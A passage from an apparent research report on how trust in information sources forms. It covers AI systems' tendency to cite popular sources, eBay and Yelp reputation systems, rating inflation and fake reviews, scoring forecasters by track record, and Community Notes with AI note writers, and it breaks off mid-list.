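These figures all describe one step, in which an agent or a person sees what others chose. The web loop has several steps, and its γ is roughly the product of their strengths. Suppose 10 percent more attention brings 8 percent more AI citations, and 8 percent more citations bring 2 percent more links and visits. Then γ is about 0.2, even though the AI systems strongly favour popular sources, so one weak step can keep the loop from locking in.

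### Which links have been measured

The best-measured link is the tendency of AI models to cite papers that are already popular. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models rewrite them with the same number of references. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the original ones. An audit of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that the median verified reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields.

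Timing explains part of the gap in the first study. All the papers came out after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't cite the newest work, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The models also softened criticism. When the authors had cited a paper to disagree with it or contrast it with their own, the models wrote a supportive sentence 12.5 to 31 percent of the time. A feedback loop that drops criticism would make a source more visible while hiding reasons to doubt it.

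Measurements conflict on the next link, whether AI answers bring human attention to the sources they cite. Pew's browsing data showed that people rarely click on those sources. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly didn't have AI Overviews yet. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, even though AI Overviews often cite Wikipedia.

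Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, compared ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones, which Google keeps out of AI Overviews. After AI Overviews spread to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12 percent relative to the adult ones. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most, the opposite of cumulative advantage. The effect had been strongest for discussions of opinions and personal experience, but most of that gain vanished after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

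Neither study measured whether gaining or losing visitors changed how often AI systems later cited the site. The association between incoming links and AI citations described earlier doesn't show whether it did either.

Other AI systems could also pass attention on by writing their own pages. In the twelve-round simulation by Alemohammad and colleagues, models wrote new papers after reading earlier ones. By the last round, models cited the first generation of AI-written papers 40 percent of the times they saw them, and the fourth and later generations about 28 percent. So whatever made papers attractive to the models mostly faded within a few generations. But the simulation left out the main part of the feedback loop, because being cited didn't make a paper easier to find.

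The last link, through training data, is mostly inferred. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on another model's output inherit some of its traits. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) suggests a similar loop in software, where AI gives better help with popular programming languages because its training data includes more of them, which makes those languages even more popular. None of these studies tracked whether a source cited by an AI entered a later model's training data and then appeared in that model's answers.

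### Do updates, fresh searches and rival systems break the loop?

An early lead could stop growing because companies replace their models every few months, AI systems search the live web, and different systems cite different pages. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, Google's AI Overviews cited mostly different pages but covered much the same topics.

But the list of pages can change without changing a source's share of citations. A website with ten good pages on heat pumps might appear in every answer, with a different page each time. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that websites ranked by their share of citations could change places within four hours, although the cited pages had hardly changed. Much of this movement is therefore probably random, and random changes around a stable average don't weaken feedback. They matter most for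 a source near the threshold, where a random drop can end its lead.

The same applies to a model update. Suppose site A is locking in with γ = 2, and a new model cuts A's odds to a fifth. If this happens after one round, the odds fall from 8 to 1.6, below the threshold of 2, and the lead collapses. If it happens a round later, they fall from 32 to 6.4, and the lead recovers.

New models tend to have similar preferences to earlier ones. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, the preferences of OpenAI's models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5, had an average correlation of 0.77. A new model also trains on more recent web data, which may contain more of whatever earlier models cited.

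Fresh retrieval limits how long a lead lasts. The wiki's feed was as fresh as possible, and the typical page attracted edits for only about an hour. Yet attention gathered on a few pages because agents copied whatever was recent. New pages can also come from websites that AI platforms already cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that ten AI platforms kept citing the same websites, many of which let anyone with an ordinary account publish. Content that the researchers placed on such sites appeared in citations and answers.

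Rival systems weaken the feedback most when they favour different sources. If only one of three equally used systems favours popular sources, the overall feedback is weaker than if all three did. But in the citation test, mixing models did little to diversify their reading lists. Rival systems also search the same web, so links that a source gains through one can help it in the others.

An AI company could measure much of this directly by leaving a random set of pages out of its citations for a few months and counting the visits, links and later citations those pages lose. Outside researchers can't run that experiment because they don't control what the systems cite.

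## Do ratings and reputation systems reward honest sources?

Download and citation counts record what people chose, usually before they knew how the choice would turn out. Since the 1990s, online marketplaces have also used *reputation systems*, such as eBay's feedback scores and Yelp's stars, which collect customers' judgments of past conduct and show them to later customers. Buyers on sites like eBay often pay strangers for goods they haven't seen, so sellers have a strong temptation to cheat, and we can see whether ratings keep them honest.

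### Why cheating shouldn't pay

Suppose a dealer sells you a batch of old postcards on eBay for $15. You pay first, as eBay buyers normally do, and the dealer could keep both the money and the cards. That would gain him g, say $10. But if you complain and the complaint ruins his reputation, he loses r on each later sale, which is the extra that buyers pay to a seller with a good name. If he expects to make n more sales, and the chance that cheating you ruins his reputation is q, honesty pays when

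g < q · n · r

The table takes r as $1.20, roughly what a good name was worth in the eBay experiment described below.

| Chance that one act of cheating ruins his reputation | Future sales he must expect for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 10% | 84 |
| 1% | 834 |

A dealer who plans to retire next week has nothing to lose. When customers don't complain, q falls, and when buyers ignore ratings, r falls. A dealer who can start again under a new name loses less than n · r.

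### What a good name is worth

Sellers with good ratings often get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one person sell under every account. Their co-author John Swanson was a postcard dealer with good ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and a bad rating from only one. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and chose at random which lot of each pair to sell under his own account and which to sell under one of seven new accounts with no ratings. He listed the two lots in different weeks and gave the same service under every account.

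The researchers dropped two pairs with mismatched starting prices. In the other 198, the established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. Allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1 percent more (p = 0.044). Part of that premium may come from buyers' own experience with Swanson, because his earlier customers accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on the established account and 11 percent on the new ones.

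Complaints made no detectable difference to sales. The team bought lots from three of its own new accounts and left one or two bad ratings on each, saying that the goods were not as described or in worse condition. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, at similar prices. The test was small, but buyers had reason to heed an early complaint. In data from one day on eBay in 1999, new sellers with a clean record drew a neutral or negative rating on 0.71 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for new sellers with exactly one earlier blemish.

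Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score on the listing (good ratings minus bad ones) and never clicked through to the comments. They cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay put it next to the score in 2003. Few readers of AI answers open the cited pages either, so a warning about a source probably has to appear in the answer itself.

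Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.24 shows as three stars and 3.26 as three and a half, even though diners rated the two restaurants almost equally. Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, compared restaurants on either side of these thresholds using revenue records from Washington State, and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Yang (2012), in *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants*, describes a Berkeley study in which an extra half star made a restaurant 19 percent more likely to fill its seats at peak times.

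In Luca's data, ratings affected only independent restaurants, and chains lost market share as Yelp spread, which suggests that diners used the stars in place of a familiar name. Diners also responded more strongly to averages based on more reviews. Trustworthy ratings would likewise give an unknown source, such as an engineer with a new website, a way to compete with familiar names.

### Five stars for nearly everyone

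In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) followed employers' ratings of workers on a large online labour market. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 percent. Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in all five marketplaces they examined.

Ratings might have risen because workers improved, so the researchers looked for measures of satisfaction that were less likely to inflate. For ten months the platform also asked employers for a rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. These private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 percent publicly gave four stars or more. Employers who called the work "terrible" in their comments gave it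 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Using the comments to estimate how satisfied employers were, the researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings over six years to lower standards.

They think this happens because employers are reluctant to give bad ratings. The worker may complain or stop cooperating, and many employers don't want to damage the worker's prospects. Once most workers have five stars, a three-star rating does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give one. Low ratings then become rarer and more damaging still.

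They could test this when the platform began publishing the private ratings, averaged in batches so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private ratings started to rise immediately, although the tone of the comments hardly changed. Fear of retaliation can't explain a rise in anonymous ratings, so the employers were probably being kind. Ratings inflated even though the platform already had a sensible defence against revenge, keeping each side's public rating hidden until both had rated or 14 days had passed.

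Rating inflation makes good ratings weaker evidence and bad ones stronger. Suppose careful workers get five stars on half their jobs and careless workers get them on a tenth. Five stars then multiplies the odds that a worker is careful by 5, and a lower rating divides them by 1.8. If the five-star rates rise to 95 and 80 percent, five stars multiplies the odds by only 1.19, while a lower rating divides them by 4.

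A long record can still separate the two groups. If ratings are inflated and a worker is equally likely to be careful or not, 24 perfect scores and one lower one raise the odds that the worker is careful to about 15 to 1. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) built a model from eBay data and a survey, and similarly found that buyers who have seen 25 transactions can identify a seller's type more than 95 percent of the time, despite biased ratings. But both calculations assume that customers know whether the sale went well, and few small websites have 25 readers who know whether the advice worked.

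### Customers who say nothing

In an earlier study of eBay by Resnick and Zeckhauser, half of buyers left a rating, and only 1 percent of the ratings for sellers were negative. Nosko and Tadelis, as cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that the median seller had 100 percent positive ratings and that a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 percent. A buyer who sees a 98 percent rating probably wouldn't realize that nine in ten sellers have a higher one.

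One reason ratings may not reward honest sources is that unhappy customers often keep quiet. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to leave bad ratings when sellers deserved them. Users apparently held back because they feared getting a bad rating in return. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) mentions a buyer who had a problem with a purchase and received a cheque for more than he had paid, along with a request not to leave a negative comment.

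Suppose two sellers each make 1,000 sales. Sixty percent of satisfied buyers leave a good rating, but only 4 percent of dissatisfied ones leave a bad one.

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied buyers | 950 | 700 |
| Good ratings | 570 | 420 |
| Bad ratings | 2 | 12 |
| Good ratings as a share of all ratings | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Good ratings as a share of all sales | 57% | 42% |

Seller B disappoints six times as many people, but the usual percentage makes the two look nearly the same. Nosko and Tadelis proposed the measure in the last row, which treats a buyer's silence as mild evidence of dissatisfaction. eBay can calculate it because it knows how many sales each seller made. A search company knows how many people opened a page, but usually can't tell how many followed the advice and regretted it.

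### Starting again under a new name

Friedman and Resnick analyse what happens when people can drop a bad reputation by registering again. In their model, each member of a large community meets a random partner each round. If both behave honestly, each gains 1. Someone who cheats an honest partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a share α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

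Honesty is easy to sustain if nobody can change names. Anyone who cheats must put up with being the victim in the next round before the others trust them again. Cheating then brings an extra 1 now and costs 2 in the next round, when the cheat gets −1 instead of 1. A member who has a chance of 1 − α of still being there will stay honest if

2(1 − α) ≥ 1

which holds as long as no more than half the members leave after each round.

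If members can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat can gain 2 in every round while honest members gain 1. The community could in theory deter cheating by threatening to stop all cooperation as soon as anybody cheats. But a single vandal or accidental mistake would then end cooperation for everyone, and in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

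The solution that survives mistakes is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans treat each other honestly but cheat newcomers with some probability p, and newcomers accept this until they become veterans themselves. In a large community where mistakes are rare, a veteran can expect 1 + αp from a round and a newcomer 1 − 2(1 − α)p, so a new name is worth (2 − α)p less than an old one. A cheat gains 1 now and suffers that loss only if still present in the next round. The smallest p that makes cheating pointless is therefore

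p = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If 10 percent of members leave after each round, p is 58 percent. Newcomers lose 0.05 on average in their first round, veterans gain 1.06 per round, and the average over everyone is 0.95, compared with 1 under complete trust. If 20 percent leave, the average falls to 0.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement that withstands occasional mistakes does noticeably better, so when people can easily change names, newcomers face distrust even if most of them are honest.

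Honest new sources of information also face distrust because of what others did. Some editors, for example, now treat unknown writers with suspicion because of invented authors. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, in which a person who claimed to be 15 posted for months before the others discovered the deception. Many parents stopped posting, members agreed to show a coordinator that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers. A good record can also take a long time to help a newcomer. Swanson's new eBay accounts collected up to 17 good ratings each in twelve weeks, but buyers didn't pay them detectably more as a result.

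An entry fee would avoid some of this waste, since a cheat would have to pay again for each new name. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out poor honest members. Suppose 10 percent of members leave after each round and money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. A fee that deters a rich member from cheating would then take about 111 units of benefit from a poor member, who can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part.

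Friedman and Resnick instead prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. A trusted organisation checks who is applying and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members then know that the holder can't start again under a new pseudonym, but nobody learns who the holder is. This could help an anonymous expert build a reputation, provided people don't lend or sell their identities.

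### Reviews for sale

Sellers can also buy a reputation. For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private online groups, mostly on Facebook, where Amazon sellers pay customers to buy a product and review it favourably. Over nine months they found about 1,500 products whose sellers did this. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. *The Market for Fake Reviews*, the longer study, found that sellers of products with many reviews and high ratings also bought fake ones.

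Many sellers cut prices and advertised more while they were buying fake reviews, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reviews. In March 2020, Amazon suddenly deleted reviews at an unusually high rate. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge gained little or nothing from those reviews, so the researchers compared them with sellers who had bought reviews at other times. The researchers estimate that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent. Products also moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for several weeks.

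Most of the products with bought reviews were probably worse than those reviews suggested. Within eight weeks of the last recruiting post, average ratings had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, one-star reviews had become more common and sales had dropped. Buying a few reviews needn't harm customers if it gets a good new product noticed, as an advertisement might, and the product then earns good ratings by itself, but that isn't what usually happened.

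Restaurants also have motives to fake reviews. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, treated the reviews that Yelp's software filters out, about 16 percent of all restaurant reviews, as a stand-in for fake ones. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews, while chains, which gain less from Yelp, were less likely to have them. Suspicious bad reviews were more common for restaurants facing more competition. The filter can't catch every fake, but separate data on businesses that Yelp caught in a sting support the main results. Independent restaurants gain most from honest ratings, so they also have the strongest reason to post fake ones.

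AI makes the text of a fake review nearly free, but sellers on Amazon also had the cost of recruiting real customers to place real orders. Sites that accept ratings only from people who completed a purchase, as eBay does, therefore keep some protection. Sites where anyone can post lose more protection, because accounts there also cost little.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, bans fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist. It also bans buying fake followers to exaggerate one's influence for commercial purposes, and it bans companies from presenting a website they control as an independent reviewer of products like their own. The last ban could cover some of the lists in which companies rank their own products first, if they present the lists as independent. Enforcing these bans requires finding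 out who wrote a review or controls a site, which may be hard.

### Rating a claim

The effect of fake ratings on Amazon faded because customers could judge the product once it arrived. Readers of a heat pump forecast have no such direct way to check it. Suppose that 1,000 people read a page that promises large savings, 20 install a heat pump, five compare a year of bills with the forecast, and one returns to the site to complain. The chance q that misleading any one reader leads to an informed complaint is then one in a thousand, while the other 999 readers can still rate the page.

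Readers who can't check a source's accuracy will have to rate it on something else, such as how clear it is or whether it says what they hoped. As with the homeowners described earlier, the page with the largest forecast savings may get the best ratings even if its forecast is wrong. This gives sources an incentive to find out what their readers believe and repeat it. In the experiments with AI advisers described earlier, people who never saw the correct answers didn't learn to distrust a bad adviser, so their star ratings probably wouldn't have warned anyone.

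A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer has the same weakness, because most people press it before they could know whether the answer was right. Adding more ratings doesn't fix this. It can give a more precise estimate of how much people like a page, which may have little to do with the page's accuracy.

Some claims can be checked almost as easily as a delivered parcel. Someone who follows instructions for resetting a boiler or runs a suggested piece of code knows within minutes whether it worked. Ratings of such advice could work about as well as ratings of sellers. When results take longer to appear, a site could accept ratings only from people who have seen the outcome, as eBay accepts them only from people who completed a sale. A homeowner would have to enter a year's heating costs before rating a forecast of savings. There would be far fewer ratings, but each would be based on the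 actual savings.

### Rating an AI agent

An AI agent that books a train ticket can earn a reputation much as a seller does, because the customer sees the ticket. An agent that answers a question about pensions is more like a web page, because the user may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

Easily replaced names are a bigger problem with agents than with people. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, operators had an average of about 88 accounts each. An operator could replace an account that had earned a bad rating, or have its accounts give each other good ratings. Friedman and Resnick's remedy, a permanent identifier, would work better here if it belonged to the operator, so that all the operator's agents shared one reputation. The operator could still switch a well-rated agent to a cheaper model, and customers would see a score that the previous model had earned.

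Agents may also rate services. If they can see earlier scores, they may follow them, as many did with download counts in the AI music market. A platform could ask each agent for its rating before showing it the others. But a hundred good ratings from agents running on the same model could still provide little more evidence than one, unless each agent had tested the service and reported what happened.

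## How could trust be weighted by track record?

A track record avoids the main weakness of star ratings, which readers often give before they know whether a source was right. To weight trust by track record, somebody has to record the source's claims with their dates, decide which came true, score them, adjust the score for difficulty and for the number of claims, and turn the result into a weight.

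### Recording and settling claims

The engineer's 200 forecasts of savings count as a record only if somebody stored them all before the bills arrived. Deciding what counts as a correct forecast is harder. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the US kept growing. That is a fair test of his advice, but testing his claim about performance requires comparing how well radiologists and AI read scans. It helps to agree on the test when the source makes the claim.

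The grading rule also affects the score. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its score is 48 percent if partial hits get no credit and 57 percent if they get half credit.

### The Brier score

Sources that state probabilities need a different kind of score. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a source that always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

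Say a heat pump has a 0.8 chance of lowering a bill. A source that says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the bill falls and 0.64 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A source that says 1.0 scores 0 or 1, and averages 0.20. In general, if the true chance is q, the average score for saying p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The source can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if p = q, so honesty gives the best average score. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The average distance between p and o is not one, because it rewards exaggeration. If q = 0.8, saying 0.8 would score 0.32 on average and saying 1.0 would score 0.20, where lower is better.

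Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 75 percent of houses save money, a source that gives every house a 75 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. A source that sorts the houses into two equal groups, and correctly gives one a 95 percent chance and the other 55 percent, scores 0.1475. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into the unavoidable uncertainty of the questions, the forecaster's calibration errors, and the forecaster's ability to tell cases apart. The difference of 0.04 here comes from the ability to tell cases apart.

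### Adjusting for difficulty

A source that only forecasts easy cases will get a good Brier score without much skill. The usual correction is to compare its score with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. For these questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The test's human forecasters include superforecasters, people chosen for excellent results in earlier forecasting tournaments. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that they scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions and the market scored 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173.

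The adjustment lets ForecastBench compare people and AI models that answered different questions. ForecastBench then converts the adjusted scores to an index, in which higher is better, using the average difficulty of all its questions. A forecaster's index can therefore change when the pool of questions does. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the pool had become harder, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

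### How many claims make a record?

Suppose a source is right 60 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. With 150 settled claims, we could require 86 right answers before believing that the source does better than guessing. A guesser would pass about 4 percent of the time, and the source would pass about 77 percent of the time. With only 20 claims and a pass mark of 15, a guesser would pass 2 percent of the time, but the source would pass only 13 percent of the time.

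Eight claims are enough to tell a source that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 50 percent of the time. Telling 55 percent from 50 takes about 600, because halving the gap in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of claims needed.

Most public records are far too short to separate skill from luck. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and one of those five had come true. Unmitigated Wisdom's *Ledger · Dataset v23*, which weights geopolitical analysts by their accuracy, has 461 settled predictions from 64 experts, or about seven each. Seventy percent of the predictions were right. If all 64 experts were equally good, luck alone would give about five of them a perfect record and leave about eight right less than half the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven AI models' forecasts of 104 football matches and found no statistically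 significant differences between the models.

Short records need shrinkage, which means moving a source's score towards the average until it has enough claims to justify a different one. A simple formula for the estimated accuracy is

(n × source's accuracy + k × average accuracy) / (n + k)

where n is the number of settled claims and k sets how quickly we let a source depart from the average. The more sources differ, the smaller k should be. If their true accuracy averages 60 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, k should be about 23. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it should be about 95.

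With k = 23, a source that was right five times out of five has an estimated accuracy of 67 percent, and one that was right 85 times out of 100 has an estimated accuracy of 80 percent. The source with the longer record therefore ranks higher, even though the other has a perfect record.

The last step is to turn accuracy into a weight. On a question with two equally likely answers, a verdict from an independent source with accuracy a multiplies the odds of its answer by a/(1 − a). This factor is about 2 for the first source and 4 for the second. If they disagree, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the second source's answer.

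### Cooke's classical model

Experts on rare events, such as nuclear plant accidents, may never build up a long record. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a method for weighting them, called the classical model. Along with the real questions, each expert answers perhaps ten "seed" questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For heat pumps, these could be about the savings in ten houses that already have a year of bills.

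For each question, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 percent, between the middle and high values 45 percent, and above the high value 5 percent. If sᵢ are the shares that actually fell into these four ranges over N seed questions and pᵢ are the expected shares, the analyst calculates

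2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and looks it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the approximate probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance, which is the expert's calibration score.

| Where the truth fell in ten questions (lowest range to highest) | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The second expert was overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. The method also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

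Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) tests the method on 33 studies. They calculated weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored higher than a simple average of all experts in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines calibration and information. Its ranges were narrower, which gave it the advantage, but the simple average was somewhat better calibrated. The method also depends on seed questions that resemble the real ones, so accurate ranges for ten modern flats are weaker evidence that an expert will be accurate about a draughty old house.

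### Multiplicative weights

Cooke's method calculates the weights once. The multiplicative-weights algorithm updates them after every outcome, which suits somebody who consults the same sources many times.

Every source starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm's forecast for each question is the weighted average of the sources' forecasts. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm multiplies each source's weight by e^(−η × loss). The loss is a number between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score for that question, and η sets how fast the weights change. For example, with Brier scores and η = 0.5, three sources that gave an event chances of 90, 60 and 20 percent would have weights of 0.995, 0.92 and 0.73 after it happened.

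The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the source that turns out to be best. With N sources, T questions and a well-chosen η, regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

For ten sources and 1,000 questions, the total regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per question. With 1,000 sources the limit rises to 59, so adding many bad sources does little harm. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if some sources deliberately build up trust and then mislead. With Brier scores and η = 0.5, the total regret never exceeds 2 ln N, which is 4.6 for ten sources, however many questions there are.

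This is a theorem, so it needs no experiment, but it guarantees only that the weighted average will do nearly as well as the best source. If all ten sources are bad, the weighted average may be bad too. Weights also matter little if the sources agree. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.94, and combining all seven models improved on a typical model by less than 0.005 Brier points. The algorithm can learn only from questions with known outcomes, so a claim about savings in 2040 would not affect the weights until then.

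### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is probably the most widely used system that weights judgments by past behaviour. Contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the equation at the heart of the main algorithm. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

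μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers this scale from the pattern of ratings, and it roughly matches left and right in politics. Every hour the algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, which cover about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. To appear, a note generally needs iₙ of at least 0.40 and fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some other checks.

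For example, raters might have a μ + iᵤ of 0.3, with fᵤ at −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

- Note A gets "helpful" from all 36 raters on the left and "not helpful" from all four on the right, so 90 percent approve. The equation fits exactly with iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = −0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.
- Note B has 20 raters on each side and an average rating of 0.8 from both. It fits with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.

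Note A has more approval, but the equation puts most of it down to shared politics.

The algorithm also shrinks scores, but towards zero instead of an average. Laprevotte calculates that this is equivalent to giving every note about nine extra ratings with no helpfulness. Note B's score drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 40/49 = 0.41, which is just enough to publish it. With 30 ratings, its score would be 0.38 and it would stay hidden.

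The scoring code X has published for Community Notes also uses raters' track records. It runs once with all raters, then checks how often each rater's early ratings matched the verdicts that notes eventually received. It then runs again without the raters who matched less than about two-thirds of the time. Ratings made after the verdict don't count, so nobody can build a record by copying it. New contributors also need a record of matching ratings before they can write notes.

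A rater's record therefore measures agreement with the eventual verdict of other raters, which may be wrong.

| Method | What earns weight | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Accurate and narrow ranges on test questions | Test questions that resemble the real ones |
| Multiplicative weights | Low total loss on past questions | Regular outcomes |
| Community Notes | Ratings that match a verdict shared across viewpoints | Raters with different viewpoints |

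Agreement across viewpoints may be evidence that a note is true when raters can check its sources. But if homeowners on the left and right all believe that heat pumps halve every bill, a note repeating this could pass. A true note could also fail because one side rejects it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI.

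The main weakness is speed. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. About a third of the 529,847 notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold would pass it too if they kept getting similar ratings. But 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes X has already published, on eight measures such as support from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule selected 75 percent of the notes X had published and about 36,000 others. Raters judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's system had published. For notes that both systems published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster,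 a modest gain on a delay of 26 hours.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI systems that propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. A new AI writer first submits 50 notes to automatic checks, for example that at least 95 percent of their links work. After that, its track record determines how many notes it can write each day. X measures this with a hit rate, which is the number of notes found helpful minus the number found unhelpful, divided by all notes that count. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Human writers, with 10.4 percent of notes found helpful and 9.0 percent found unhelpful, would have a hit rate of 1.4 percent.

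One AI system built by X's team wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed in June 2026. It proposed 41 percent of notes, but its notes received only 22 percent of the ratings, partly because it quickly deletes notes that look likely to fail. A year after AI writers arrived, the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86 percent. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI-written proposals and 30 percent had only human-written ones.

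These figures show that AI can write notes people find helpful. But the system trains on what raters liked before, so its success is weaker evidence that the notes are accurate.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average, even though X labels them as AI-written. The advantage was largest among centrists, at about 10 percentage points, and smallest on the right. But X published only 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones.

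The AI's notes usually came after human notes, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The AI's notes got a median of 22 ratings, and human notes got 51. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. So a good note can score lower because it got less attention.

According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X has used an AI to draft some notes since February 2026, and contributors improve these drafts with ratings and written suggestions.

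### Reliability tracking

Most people whose claims matter have never signed up to a forecasting site, and nobody scores what they say. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes that AI could do it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Its "reliability tracking" would work like this:

1. Collect a person's or organisation's public statements.
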